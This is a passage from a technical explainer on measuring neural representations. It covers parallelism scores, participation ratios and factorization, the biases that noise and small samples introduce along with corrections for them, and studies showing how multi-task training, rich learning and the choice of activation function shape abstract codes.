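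The problem shows up in the PS for colour, which is only 0.22. If shape and colour both score exactly 1, the interaction must lie along both of their directions, which is possible only if the two directions lie on the same line or the interaction is zero. Perfect scores for both variables therefore guarantee a factorised code, provided that their directions lie on different lines.

### More than two variables

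With three two-valued variables, such as shape, colour and size, the coding vectors for shape contain four components. One is the contribution of shape alone, and the others are its interactions with colour, with size and with both together. If all four are perpendicular, the shortcut formula for the PS gives

PS = (nφ − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of contexts and φ is the share of the coding vectors' squared length that comes from shape alone. With two contexts, this reduces to the earlier formula. When φ is 1/2, the PS is 0 for two contexts, 1/3 for four and close to 1/2 for very many. The same balance between a variable and its interactions therefore gives a higher score in tasks with more variables, which matters when researchers compare scores from different experiments.

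An interaction between colour and size does not affect the coding vectors for shape, because it contributes equally to the responses to a circle and a triangle of the same colour and size. The PS for shape can therefore be 1 even when colour and size interact strongly. A perfect score for one variable shows that its coding direction is consistent, but not that the whole code is factorised.

### The same participation ratio for opposite codes

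The components also determine the PR. Over the four conditions, s, c and sc are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If **a**, **b** and **d** are perpendicular, the covariance eigenvalues are therefore S, C and I, and

PR = (S + C + I)² / (S² + C² + I²)

In the table, S and C stay at 1 while the interaction I increases. These are the proportions of the distorted square, with I = 4h². Colour and shape have the same PS because their contributions are equally strong.

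| I | PR | PS for shape, natural pairs | PS for shape, best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.45 | −0.43 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The codes with I = 0 and I = 4 are the perfect square and the distorted square at h = 1. They have the same PR, but shape transfers only in the first. The PS distinguishes them because the direction from circle to triangle is the same in red and blue pictures when there is no interaction, but turns by 127 degrees between them when I = 4.

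In this example, every PR from 2 up to, but not including, 3 corresponds to two values of I, one below 1 and one above it. Each PS corresponds to only one value of I, because the PS falls steadily as the interaction grows. As I increases without limit, the PR approaches 1 and the PS approaches −1, the score of a population that responds only to the XOR.

Representations with the same PS can also have different PRs. The square, the rectangle three times as long as it is wide and the 60-degree parallelogram all have a PS of 1 for both variables, but their PRs are 2, 1.22 and 1.6, respectively. The PR depends on the relative strengths of shape and colour and on the angle between them, but the PS depends on neither when the interaction is zero.

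If the interaction is nonzero and the components are perpendicular, however, the scores for shape and colour together determine the PR. A PS of 0.8 for shape means S is nine times I, and a PS of 0 for colour means C equals I. The eigenvalues are therefore in the proportions 9, 1 and 1, and the PR is 1.46. A network with those two scores but a different PR over its condition means cannot have components that are all perpendicular.

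Using the best pairing can also give a high score to a code whose coding directions are unrelated in the natural pairs. With S = 9, C = 1 and I = 9, the natural pairs give shape a PS of 0, because S and I are equal. The diagonal pairing gives (S − C) / (S + C), which is 0.8. Shape does have a consistent direction in this code, but it is consistent across the two sides of the XOR grouping, not across the two colours. A decoder trained on red pictures would therefore be at chance on blue ones, despite the high score.

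### Parallel coding with skewed axes

The PS compares coding vectors for the same variable, so it does not test whether different variables have perpendicular axes. In the earlier example, moving the flat square's two blue corners 0.6 units to the right makes a parallelogram. The coding vector for shape is (1, 0) in both colours, and the coding vector for colour is (0.6, 1) for both shapes. Both variables still have a PS of 1, as they would after a shift of any size.

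Even so, a shape decoder fitted to red pictures mislabels blue circles in this code. The coding directions match, but the decoder's boundary is in the wrong place for blue pictures. Bernardi and colleagues give the parallelogram as one reason that high scores for several variables do not guarantee good generalization.

Lindsey and Issa (2024) measure this missing property in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* and call it factorization. They use the word to mean that different variables occupy perpendicular parts of the activity space, which is a different requirement from adding fixed contributions. Their main measure is the share of the variance caused by one variable that lies outside the space occupied by the others.

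To compute it for object pose, Lindsey and Issa start with 100 base scenes and generate ten versions of each that differ only in pose. The variance among those versions is the variance caused by pose. They then average the responses over the ten versions of each scene, which removes most of the effect of pose, and find the principal components that explain 90 per cent of the remaining variance between scenes. The score is 1 minus the fraction of the pose variance that lies within those components. A second version directly compares the covariance matrices for the two sources of variation and needs no threshold. They liken the difference between the two versions to the difference between counting principal components up to a threshold and computing the PR.

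For two variables that each shift the activity along one fixed axis, the score is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the axes. The table compares this score with the PS. In the last row, the angle between each variable's own coding vectors changes instead of the angle between the axes.

| Arrangement of condition means | PS for shape | Lindsey and Issa's factorization score |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 |
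| Parallelogram at 60 degrees | 1 | 0.75 |
| Square with the blue corners shifted by 0.6 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Distorted square, h = 1 | −0.6 | 1 |

The last row comes from applying Lindsey and Issa's main measure to the four condition means. Changing the shape moves the activity along **a** and **d**. Averaging over shapes leaves only the effect of colour, which is along **b**. Since **b** is perpendicular to both **a** and **d**, none of the shape variance lies along the colour axis, and the score is perfect. Lindsey and Issa expect a fully factorised representation to be highly abstract, but they note that their measure does not require parallel coding within a variable's own space. In this example, shape and colour both have perfect factorization scores, even though the coding direction of each largely reverses when the other variable changes.

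Lindsey and Issa also tested whether perpendicular axes matter for reading information from the brain. They used recordings from 128 sites in each of two macaque visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. They rotated the average responses to the objects so that the differences between objects lay along the main directions of variation within each object. The rotation did not change how much the responses varied between or within objects, but it made a decoder much worse at identifying which of 64 objects the monkey had seen. In a code where identity and pose simply add, this rotation would leave the PS at 1, so the score could not have been used to predict this drop in accuracy.

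### The linear representation hypothesis

In machine learning, the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in their activity space. The consistency of direction that the PS measures is part of this hypothesis. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. If gender has a linear representation, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Gender here corresponds to shape in the picture example, and royal status corresponds to colour.

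Researchers have made the hypothesis precise by requiring that every change in a concept, with everything else held constant, moves the representation along a positive multiple of one fixed vector. The set of these multiples is called a cone. Yang and colleagues prove that two coding vectors meet this condition exactly when their PS is 1. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − PS), which is zero only if the scaled vectors are identical. A PS of 1 therefore means that the original vectors point in the same direction, although their lengths can differ. The result extends to any number of contexts, since an average cosine can equal 1 only if every cosine does.

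A PS of −1 does not satisfy the hypothesis because the multiples must be positive, even though the coding vectors lie along one line. In that case, the change from circle to triangle in red pictures has the same direction as the change from triangle to circle in blue ones. Adding a "triangle" vector learned from red pictures would make the representation of a blue triangle less like a triangle.

The condition allows coding vectors to differ in length, so it is weaker than factorisation. The trapezoid satisfies it for shape, but adding the red coding vector to the blue circle gives (1.4, 0.5), past the blue triangle at (0.6, 0.5). Completing an analogy by vector arithmetic, such as computing "king" − "man" + "woman" to reach "queen", requires the differences to match in both length and direction. A PS of 1 therefore supports using one direction to detect a concept in every context, but adding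 the concept to the activity may still require a different step size in each.

The equivalence applies to the points the researcher uses to compute the coding vectors. When these points are condition means, a PS of 1 shows that the average effect of shape has a consistent direction. Individual pictures can still depart from that direction, because variation that averages to zero within a condition doesn't affect the means. If the hypothesis covers every matched pair of pictures or words, the researcher also has to compare the coding vectors of individual pairs.

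## How noise and limited sampling change both measures

The values so far were calculated from exact condition means, but real measurements contain noise and cover a limited number of inputs. Noise usually raises the participation ratio (PR) and moves the parallelism score (PS) towards zero, while a small sample lowers the PR. These biases can make a perfectly factorised code look like one with an unrelated pattern for every condition.

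### Where noise enters

Input noise alters a picture before the network processes it, so the network's weights determine how much of the noise reaches the hidden layer. Hidden noise is random numbers added directly to the hidden units' activity. Estimation error comes from averaging a limited number of samples to estimate a condition mean. It occurs even in a network with no randomness, because pictures of red circles differ in size and position, so the mean activity for ten of them will differ from the mean for ten thousand.

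Noise during training changes the weights that the network learns and may itself encourage abstract codes, while noise during measurement changes only the scores. Rubruck and colleagues trained small networks to sort eight stimuli, and on every training trial they added fresh Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the output of each of the 32 hidden units. To compute the PR, they turned the noise off and took the network's response to each stimulus. Every condition was a single fixed input, so these eight responses were the exact condition means.

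With the noise left on, the PR would have been much higher. Suppose the condition means had a total variance of 32, equal to that of the noise. The average PR, computed from individual noisy responses, would then have been about 4.0 instead of 1.09 after training on a single feature, and about 9.2 instead of 2.93 after training on an exclusive-or (XOR). Eight condition means cannot have a PR above 7, so a value of 9.2 would mostly reflect the noise.

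Because the PR ignores scale, a PR computed without noise cannot show whether the differences between conditions are large enough to stand out from the noise. In their networks with a frozen hidden layer, Rubruck and colleagues made the random starting weights a hundred times larger than usual, because the readout could learn nothing from activity much smaller than the noise. They also measured test accuracy with the noise on, averaging over 400 random draws, so their accuracy scores depend on scale, unlike their PR.

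Averaging many noisy responses gives the noise-free condition means only if the noise is added after each unit's nonlinear function, as it was in these networks. A rectified unit, for example, outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs on unchanged. Without noise, an input of zero produces an output of zero. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added before rectification, the unit removes the negative fluctuations but keeps the positive ones, so the average output approaches 0.40 rather than zero as more responses are averaged.

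### Noise raises the participation ratio

Noise that is independent between units and has the same variance σ² in each adds σ² to every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, including those that were zero. For N units,

PR = (Σλ + Nσ²)² / Σ(λ + σ²)²

where λ stands for the noise-free eigenvalues and both sums run over all N of them.

If the noise-free activity of 100 units has only two nonzero eigenvalues, both equal to 10, its PR is 2. Adding independent noise with variance σ² = 0.1 to each unit raises the total variance from 20 to 30 but the sum of the squared eigenvalues only from 200 to 205, so the PR rises to 900/205, or about 4.4. When σ² = 1, the PR is 14,400/340, or about 42.

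At σ² = 0.1, the noise along any one direction is only 1 per cent of the variance along each task direction. The PR still more than doubles, because the 98 previously empty directions now hold almost a third of the total variance. Noise spread thinly over many directions multiplies the PR by about (1 + r)², where r is the ratio of total noise variance to total signal variance. Here r is 0.5, so the estimated PR is 4.5.

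Noise shared across units can lower the PR instead. If all the noise in this example lay along one direction perpendicular to the task directions, with a variance of 100, the eigenvalues would be 100, 10 and 10, and the PR would fall to 1.4.

### Weights can confine input noise or spread it

Input noise reaches the hidden layer through the weights. If the layer is linear with weight matrix W, independent noise of variance σ² on each input produces hidden noise with covariance σ²WWᵀ. The hidden noise therefore lies in the column space of W.

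Suppose a network has 100 inputs and 100 hidden units. Two task directions in the input each have a variance of 10, and noise adds a variance of 1 along all 100 input directions, so the PR of the input is 42. If the weights pass only the two task directions, with equal strength, they block the noise in the other 98, so the hidden covariance has two equal nonzero eigenvalues and the PR is 2, however strong the noise is. If the weights are independent random numbers, noise from every input direction reaches the hidden units, and the PR is about 30.

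Without input noise, both hidden layers would have a PR close to 2, so measuring with input noise can reveal a difference between networks that a noise-free measurement would miss. Hidden noise does not reveal this difference, because it enters after the weights and spreads over all the units regardless of what the network has learned.

### Small samples lower the participation ratio

A researcher who measures P inputs estimates the covariance matrix from P points. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the centred activity vectors, the denominator of the estimated PR is the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all P² pairs. For two different inputs, the expected value of this square is Tr(C²), which is the correct denominator. But P of the pairs match an input with itself, and these contribute the fourth power of the vector's length. When the variance is spread over many directions, the squared lengths are all close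 to Tr(C), so each self-pair contributes about Tr(C)². The denominator is therefore too large by about Tr(C)²/P. Dividing by the numerator, Tr(C)², gives

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/P

A true PR of 100 measured from 50 Gaussian samples comes out at 1/(0.01 + 0.02), or about 33.

| True PR | Measured from 50 samples | From 500 | From 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
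| 100 | 33 | 83 | 98 |

Small samples barely affect a low PR but severely reduce a high one. Noise and sampling errors can also occur together. In the example with two eigenvalues of 10 and σ² = 1, the PR measured from 50 samples would be about 23, between the noise-free value of 2 and the noisy value of 42.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a more general formula that also accounts for measuring only some of the units. It adds 1/Q to the right-hand side, where Q is the number of units measured. The derivation assumes that all inputs evoke responses of similar overall size. If half the inputs evoke almost no response, 50 samples lower the measured PR as much as 25 would, and a true PR of 100 is measured as about 20.

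This bias makes fixed thresholds unreliable. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes language-model research that at first treated any PR below 30 as a warning that activity was too low-dimensional for certain tests. With 64 samples, a true PR of 40 would measure only about 25 and fall below the threshold. Reblitz-Richardson now compares each PR with several reference values, including the sample ceiling of P − 1 and the PR after shuffling each unit's values separately across inputs. Shuffling preserves every unit's variance but destroys the correlations, so the shuffled PR estimates the value for unrelated units with the same number of samples.

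The bootstrap, a common way to compute confidence intervals, lowers the PR further. It draws P samples with replacement from the original P, so some inputs appear more than once. These repeats act as extra self-pairs and raise the 1/P term to about 2/P. In the example with a true PR of 100 and 50 samples, the measured value is 33, but the bootstrap values centre on about 20. Reblitz-Richardson avoids this problem by drawing smaller subsets without repeats.

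### Measuring only some of the units

Researchers can usually record every unit of an artificial network, but only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain. The recorded neurons then have a lower PR than the whole population. If pairwise correlations again have a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula from Dahmen and colleagues gives a PR of 74 for 275 units and 99 for 10,000. By the same formula, a wide layer can have a higher PR than a narrow one even when their correlations are equally strong.

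Dahmen and colleagues use this relationship to extrapolate from recorded neurons to a larger population, assuming the recorded neurons have typical variances and correlations. They tested the method on imaging data from the mouse frontal cortex, with up to 13,399 neurons per recording. They predicted the PR of much larger sets from random sets of 275 neurons, then measured it directly. On average, the true value was within one standard deviation of the prediction. That standard deviation was typically 28 per cent of the true value, so a single extrapolation is only a rough estimate.

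The extrapolation also depends on the number of time points or trials used to estimate the correlations. Unrelated units measured at 100 time points will have chance correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.1. These would make the extrapolated PR level off near 100, although the true PR grows with every added unit. Dahmen and colleagues therefore subtract the expected effect of chance correlations before extrapolating.

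### Noise shrinks the parallelism score

Let u be the true coding vector for shape in red pictures. With m samples per condition, the noise in each condition mean has a variance of σ²/m per unit. Subtracting one mean from another to estimate u doubles that variance, so over N units the noise adds 2Nσ²/m to the expected squared length of the estimate.

The coding vector for blue pictures comes from different samples, so its noise is independent of the noise in the red one. The errors cancel on average in the dot product of the two vectors, but not in their lengths. The cosine therefore has the correct numerator on average and a denominator that is too large. If the two coding vectors have the same true length,

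PS(measured) ≈ PS(true) × ‖u‖² / (‖u‖² + 2Nσ²/m)

When the noise differs between units, the total noise variance takes the place of Nσ².

Suppose ‖u‖² = 4, N = 100 and σ² = 1. With ten samples per condition, noise adds 20 to the squared length of 4, so a true PS of 1 is estimated as 4/24, or about 0.17. With 1,000 samples per condition, noise adds 0.2, and the estimate rises to about 0.95. The table also gives the PR of the four estimated condition means when their true arrangement is a square.

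| Samples per condition | PR of the means | PS for shape |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.85 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| No noise | 2 | 1 |

With ten samples, the square resembles the regular tetrahedron, which has a PR of 3 and a PS of 0. This happens because noise in the condition means adds the same amount, Nσ²/(4m), to the strengths of shape (S), colour (C) and their interaction (I). Here S and C rise from 1 to 3.5, and I rises from 0 to 2.5. The PS, (S − I)/(S + I), is then 0.17, although the true code has no interaction.

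Noise shrinks the PS more when a variable is weakly coded. If the coding vectors for colour were twice as long as those for shape, then with ten samples per condition, a true PS of 1 would be measured as 0.44 for colour and 0.17 for shape. Similarly, a PS that rises across layers or during training may mean that the coding directions are becoming more parallel, or only that the coding vectors are growing longer relative to the noise. Noise also hides reversals, because it moves negative scores towards zero. In the same example, a true PS of −0.6 for shape would be measured as −0.1.

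Recording more units does not remove the bias. Doubling the number of equally informative units doubles both ‖u‖² and the noise term, so the ratio stays the same. The extra units do reduce the scatter between repeated measurements, which can make the wrong value look more precise.

### Coding vectors that share a condition

The PS formula assumes that the coding vectors have independent errors. This is true in the shape example because each condition contributes to only one coding vector. Other comparisons can use the same condition twice. To test whether the axes for shape and colour are perpendicular, a researcher might compare the vector from red circle to red triangle with the vector from red circle to blue circle. Any error in the mean for red circles shifts both vectors the same way, which raises their cosine.

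With N units, the shared error adds Nσ²/m to the expected dot product. If the activity is pure noise, each vector has an expected squared length of 2Nσ²/m, so the cosine is about 0.5. In the example with ten samples per condition, two perpendicular axes would have a measured cosine of 10/24, or 0.42, an angle of 65 degrees.

The bias is downward if the shared condition ends one vector and starts the other. For example, suppose a researcher compares the step from small to medium with the step from medium to large. Any error in the medium mean is added to the first step and subtracted from the second, so pure noise gives a cosine of about −0.5. In both cases, computing the shared mean from separate samples for each vector removes the bias.

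### Correcting the participation ratio

The simplest way to remove hidden noise from an artificial network is to turn it off during measurement. Differences between pictures of the same condition remain, and reducing their effect requires averaging over more pictures.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* corrects for small samples by leaving out the self-pairs that cause the bias. Its estimator averages over pairs of different inputs instead of all P² pairs, and does the same for units when the data cover only some of them. The method needs at least four inputs because the activity also has to be centred without reusing an input. Its estimates of the PR's numerator and denominator are unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias, which becomes visible when there are very few inputs or units.

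The paper tested the estimator on simulated data with a true dimension of 50. With 200 inputs and 100 units, the formula for the uncorrected PR gives about 29, while the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. The paper also applied the estimator to the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected PR was far too low in every layer, but it still rose and fell across layers in roughly the same pattern. Correcting for the number of units made almost no difference because the data included all 4,096 units in each layer.

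Noise requires a separate correction. A researcher can present the same inputs twice and multiply the activity from one run by the activity from the other to get a cross-covariance matrix. If the noise is independent between runs, it cancels from the matrix's expected value. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* combines this step with the removal of self-pairs, so two runs are enough to correct both biases. The method fails if the noise is correlated between runs, as it is when a brain recording drifts slowly. In an artificial network, reusing the same random seed would make the noise identical in both runs and leave the bias in place.

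Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, apply a related idea to data with two noisy views of the same underlying variables. They train a pair of networks to keep the information that the views share, then compute a PR from the cross-covariance of the networks' outputs. This PR estimates the number of shared variables, not the number of linear dimensions. In simulations with up to 500 observed variables, added noise reduced the estimated amount of shared information but not the inferred number of dimensions. Two standard methods based on distances between neighbouring points gave much higher estimates of dimension under the same noise. The PR method needed about 1,000 samples in the two main test cases, and it failed when there were too few samples to reveal the shared signal.

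### Correcting the parallelism score

For the PS, only the lengths of the coding vectors need correcting. A researcher can split the samples of each condition into two halves, compute the coding vector from each half, and take the dot product of the two vectors. Because the noise in the halves is independent, this product estimates the true ‖u‖². Using this estimate in the denominator, with the usual dot product between contexts in the numerator, removes the main bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) recommends a similar correction for comparing two neural systems recorded separately, splitting the samples only for the terms that compare a system with itself and using full averages for the terms that compare the two systems.

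The correction can fail when the data are very noisy. With ten samples per condition in the earlier example, the split-half estimate of ‖u‖² averages 4 but has a standard deviation of 4.4. The estimate is often close to zero or negative, which makes the corrected PS very large or undefined. Averaging over all pairs of different samples, as *Centered Kernel Distance* suggests for its own measure, lowers the standard deviation to about 3.5. With 100 samples per condition, the standard deviation is 0.7 even with a single split, which is low enough for the correction to be useful.

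Reliability correction makes the same adjustment in another way. The reliability of a coding vector is the expected cosine between two independent estimates of it. Splitting ten samples per condition in half gives two estimates from five samples each, with a cosine r of about 0.09. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts this to the reliability of the full sample, which is 0.17. Dividing the measured PS of 0.17 by this reliability recovers the true score of 1. When the contexts have different reliabilities, the divisor is the square root of their product.

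The accuracy of the corrected PS depends on the accuracy of the reliability estimate. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) tested ways of estimating the highest score a perfect model could reach on noisy brain data. Two of them overestimated this ceiling when there were few trials and the true ceiling was low. Overestimating reliability would leave the PS too low even after correction.

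Extrapolation avoids estimating the noise directly. Under the formulas, 1/PS is linear in 1/m and 1/PR is linear in 1/P. A researcher can compute either measure on subsets of different sizes, fit a line to its reciprocal, and extrapolate to an infinite sample. For example, if PR is 33 with 50 samples and 50 with 100 samples, the extrapolated PR is 100. In the PS example, 1/PS is 6 with ten samples and 1.5 with 100, which extrapolates to 1.

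Real data may not follow such a simple curve, so the fit should use more than two sample sizes. Even a good fit can give the wrong answer. In its simulations, *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* found that many combinations of settings produced the same curves from different true ceilings.

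## How training produces parallel, low-dimensional activity

Bernardi and colleagues found abstract codes in simulated multi-layer networks as well as in monkeys. The networks' representations had high cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) for several variables at once and high shattering dimensionality, as in the distorted square.

Good task performance alone does not explain such codes. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) point out in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* that a linear readout can do equally well with a regular tetrahedron, where the parallelism score (PS) is 0. Something about training must therefore favour the square.

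### Learning many tasks at once

Johnston and Fusi began with a code designed to be far from abstract. Their stimuli had five latent variables with Gaussian distributions. They trained a network to convert each set of five values into the activity of 500 units, maximizing the participation ratio (PR) of the activity while ensuring that the five values could still be reconstructed from it. The resulting code had a PR of nearly 200, compared with 5 for the latent variables, and only about 4 per cent of the units were active for any one stimulus. A linear classifier trained on half of the stimulus space did well there, but its accuracy fell sharply in the other half.

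This code was the input to a second network, whose layers narrowed from 250 units to a final hidden layer of 50. The second network learned multiple yes-or-no tasks at once. For each task, a random flat boundary through the five-dimensional latent space divided the stimuli into two categories. Training used only the category labels as targets, not the latent values.

After training on a single task, activity in the final hidden layer had collapsed onto one line, with the two answers far apart. The layer had lost most other information, so decoders for the latent variables did badly even in the region where they were trained. Training on two tasks produced a mostly two-dimensional code for two mixtures of the latent variables. Transfer approached its maximum as the number of tasks rose above five. With eight tasks, classifiers for random categories that the network had not learned passed 90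 per cent accuracy in the untrained half of the space. With nine, the r² of a regression that predicted the latent values there passed 0.8. The regression result is more surprising because the training labels specified which side of a boundary a stimulus was on but not how far away it was.

Less informative training raised the number of tasks required, but not by much:

| Training tasks | Tasks for 90% classifier transfer | Tasks for regression r² of 0.8 |
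|---|---|---|
| Boundaries through the centre of the space | 8 | 9 |
| Off-centre boundaries, giving unequal categories | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only half of the space | 14 | 14 |
| Each training example has a label for only one task | 11 | 14 |

Networks with every layer as wide as the input also developed abstract codes, so the narrow final layer did not cause the effect. Networks trained by reinforcement learning on about ten tasks, with rewards and penalties instead of correct answers, developed them too. When the inputs were images of chairs and simple shapes that a pretrained vision network had already processed, classifier transfer was strong and regression transfer was moderately high.

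Transfer was weaker for some highly tangled inputs, and in the most extreme case, regression transfer stayed at chance. Linear decoders did poorly on these inputs even when trained on the whole space, so Johnston and Fusi suggest that the input may need to be linearly separable before a network can form a fully abstract code.

### Why the tasks limit the number of dimensions

To explain these results, Johnston and Fusi analyse a simplified network with P tasks, D latent variables and a linear readout W. The target labels for a stimulus **x** are **y** = sign(A**x**), where each row of the matrix A is a direction perpendicular to one task's boundary. If the hidden activity **r** could move freely to reduce the squared error, each training step would change it by

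Δ**r** = μWᵀ(**y** − W**r**)

where μ is the learning rate. The first term adds a linear transform of the target labels. Training therefore strengthens a component of the activity that has the same dimensionality as the labels.

To find that dimensionality, take two tasks whose boundary directions have length 1 and dot product ρ. The covariance of their labels, coded as +1 and −1, is

1 − (2/π) arccos ρ ≈ (2/π)ρ

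The approximation holds when ρ is small, as it usually is for random directions in a space with many variables. Apart from the factor 2/π, these are the covariances of A**x**, the signed distances from the boundaries. With P tasks and D coordinates in **x**, A**x** spans min(P, D) dimensions. With two tasks and five variables, the labels therefore depend on only two mixtures of the variables. With ten tasks, they depend on ten overlapping mixtures of the same five variables, so a five-dimensional code can support nearly all of the labels.

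The approximation is less accurate for the variance of a single label, which it gives as 2/π when the exact value is 1. A label can be split into a part proportional to the distance from the boundary, which accounts for 64 per cent of the variance, and a remainder caused by the sudden step at the boundary. The remainders of different tasks are almost uncorrelated, so they spread over all P dimensions. Calculated from the exact covariances, the PR of the labels for ten random tasks on five variables is about 5.3, and it approaches a limit of about 10 as more tasks are added. The labels are therefore not strictly five-dimensional, but their PR is still far lower than that of an input code with a PR of 200.

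Johnston and Fusi tested the explanation with tasks that ignored the latent structure. They divided each variable into two or three sections, which split the space into 32 or 243 compartments, and randomly assigned each compartment to a category. These grid tasks are only weakly correlated with one another. The labels for 15 grid tasks have a PR of about 10 with 32 compartments and 14 with 243, compared with 6.3 for 15 tasks with flat boundaries. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not recover the latent variables, and their codes became less abstract as the number of compartments increased.

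Adding grid tasks to 15 flat-boundary tasks reduced abstraction much less, and the code remained strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks. The flat-boundary tasks all strengthen the same few directions, whereas each grid task adds its own small component. The resulting geometry resembles a distorted square or cube. Bernardi and colleagues' networks had a similar geometry without learning anything like the grid tasks, so the distortion can also arise without such tasks.

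### Learning from noisy observations

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, extended the approach to networks that receive a sequence of noisy observations. In the main experiments, each trial had a true point in a two-dimensional space. At each of 20 time steps, the network received this point with new Gaussian noise added and its coordinates scrambled by a fixed random network. At the end, it had to report which side of each of several lines the true point was on.

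The researchers trained recurrent networks, which update their hidden activity at each step from the new input and their previous activity. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the true point from the hidden activity, using trials from three quadrants of the space, and tested it on the fourth. Across five networks, the median r² was 0.96 in the left-out quadrant, compared with 0.97 when the regression's training data covered all four.

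GPT-2-style transformers, the type of network used in language models, transferred very well with only two tasks, and their axes for the two variables were already nearly perpendicular. Recurrent networks needed many more tasks before their axes were nearly perpendicular. In tests with more variables, both types of network transferred poorly when there were fewer tasks than variables. Transformers transferred almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as variables, but recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many variables.

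Vafidis and colleagues also prove that any network that performs such tasks optimally must encode an estimate of the true point. An optimal network outputs the probability that the point is on a given side of each boundary. If the average of t observations lies at a distance d on that side, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability is

p = Φ(d√t / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This equation can be solved for d. With σ = 0.2 and four observations, for example, a probability of 0.84 means a distance of 0.1, and a probability of 0.98 means a distance of about 0.2. In two dimensions, the distances from two lines that cross are enough to locate the point. In D dimensions, it takes D boundaries with independent directions, which is why the number of tasks must be at least D.

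Without noise, the correct probability is 1 at both distances. The outputs then depend only on the side of the boundary, so a network can be optimal without encoding the distance. The guarantee therefore holds only when σ > 0.

The hidden activity encodes the estimate almost linearly if the network passes a weighted sum of that activity through an S-shaped function, such as the logistic function, to produce probabilities. The logistic function has nearly the same shape as Φ, so the weighted sum is nearly proportional to the distance.

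This proof requires noise, but abstract codes can emerge without it, as Johnston and Fusi found with noise-free inputs. In the recurrent networks, activity settled onto a two-dimensional sheet of stable states, one for each estimated location, only when the networks were trained with input noise. When Vafidis and colleagues increased the noise during training but kept it at 0.2 during testing, transfer improved, although training accuracy fell to just above 90 per cent. With enough extra noise, training on as few as three tasks could match the transfer achieved with about twelve.

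The theorem guarantees a linear readout that works across the whole space, which is a weaker property than a PS of 1. For example, in the distorted square with h = 1/2, the first coordinate gives the shape correctly in all four conditions, but the PS is 0 and transfer is at chance. The measured transfer to a left-out quadrant is therefore better evidence of parallel coding than the theorem.

### Rich and lazy learning

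A network can also learn a task while leaving its hidden layer almost unchanged, which is called lazy learning. If the starting weights are large, the hidden units already respond strongly and in many different ways. The readout can often fit the task by combining those responses, so the hidden weights change little relative to their size. If the starting weights are small, the hidden activity is weak and the hidden weights have to grow. In this case, called rich learning, they grow in the directions that reduce the error, so the features come to reflect the task.

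*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compared lazy and rich learning by changing only the scale of the starting weights. The networks received an image of a blurred blob and a context cue that indicated whether to judge the blob's horizontal or vertical position. The lazy networks, with a weight scale of 3.0, learned up to ten times faster than the rich ones, with a scale of 0.01.

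The rich networks had lower-dimensional activity. Six principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance in their hidden layer, compared with nine in the lazy networks. The rich networks kept their full accuracy when the researchers removed all but three components, while the lazy networks needed eight. The rich networks were also more accurate when the input was noisy.

However, rich learning did not produce a factorised code for horizontal position, vertical position and context. The lazy networks largely preserved the grid of input positions in both contexts. The rich networks compressed whichever position was irrelevant, so horizontal position affected activity strongly in one context and weakly in the other. The task required this interaction between position and context. Brain scans of people doing a similar task showed the same pattern in frontal and parietal regions.

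This case also shows the difference between a code's dimension and its PS. Flesch and colleagues fitted a model to the networks and found almost no rotation of the axes between contexts. The long and short coding vectors for horizontal position should therefore be nearly parallel, as in the trapezoid, and the PS across contexts would be high if noise did not swamp the short vector.

### How the activation function affects the code

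Alleman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to give one answer for samples from two of four randomly placed clusters and another for samples from the other two. They compared two activation functions, the nonlinear functions that units apply to their summed inputs. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) levels off at −1 and 1, while the rectified linear function (ReLU) levels off only for negative sums.

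Both kinds of network learned the task, but tanh networks had a higher PS and CCGP for the trained label. ReLU networks preserved more of the inputs' arrangement. During training, the other ways of grouping the clusters became easier to decode from ReLU networks and harder to decode from tanh networks.

The difference comes from how each function controls learning in a single unit. In Alleman and colleagues' simplified analysis, the unit's input weights **w** change by

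Δ**w** = Σ εᵢ f′(**w**·**x**ᵢ) **x**ᵢ

where εᵢ is the output error for input **x**ᵢ multiplied by the unit's readout weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. Suppose two inputs have the same label and equal errors, and the unit's weighted sums for them are 2 and 0.5. The slope of tanh is 0.07 at 2 and 0.79 at 0.5, so the second input has 11 times as much influence on the weights, and the unit's responses to the two inputs become more similar. ReLU has a slope of 1 for both inputs, so nothing evens out the responses. If the second sum is negative, its slope is zero, and the unit learns only from the first input. Many ReLU units therefore specialise in one cluster, as in the code with one unit per conjunction of shape and colour.

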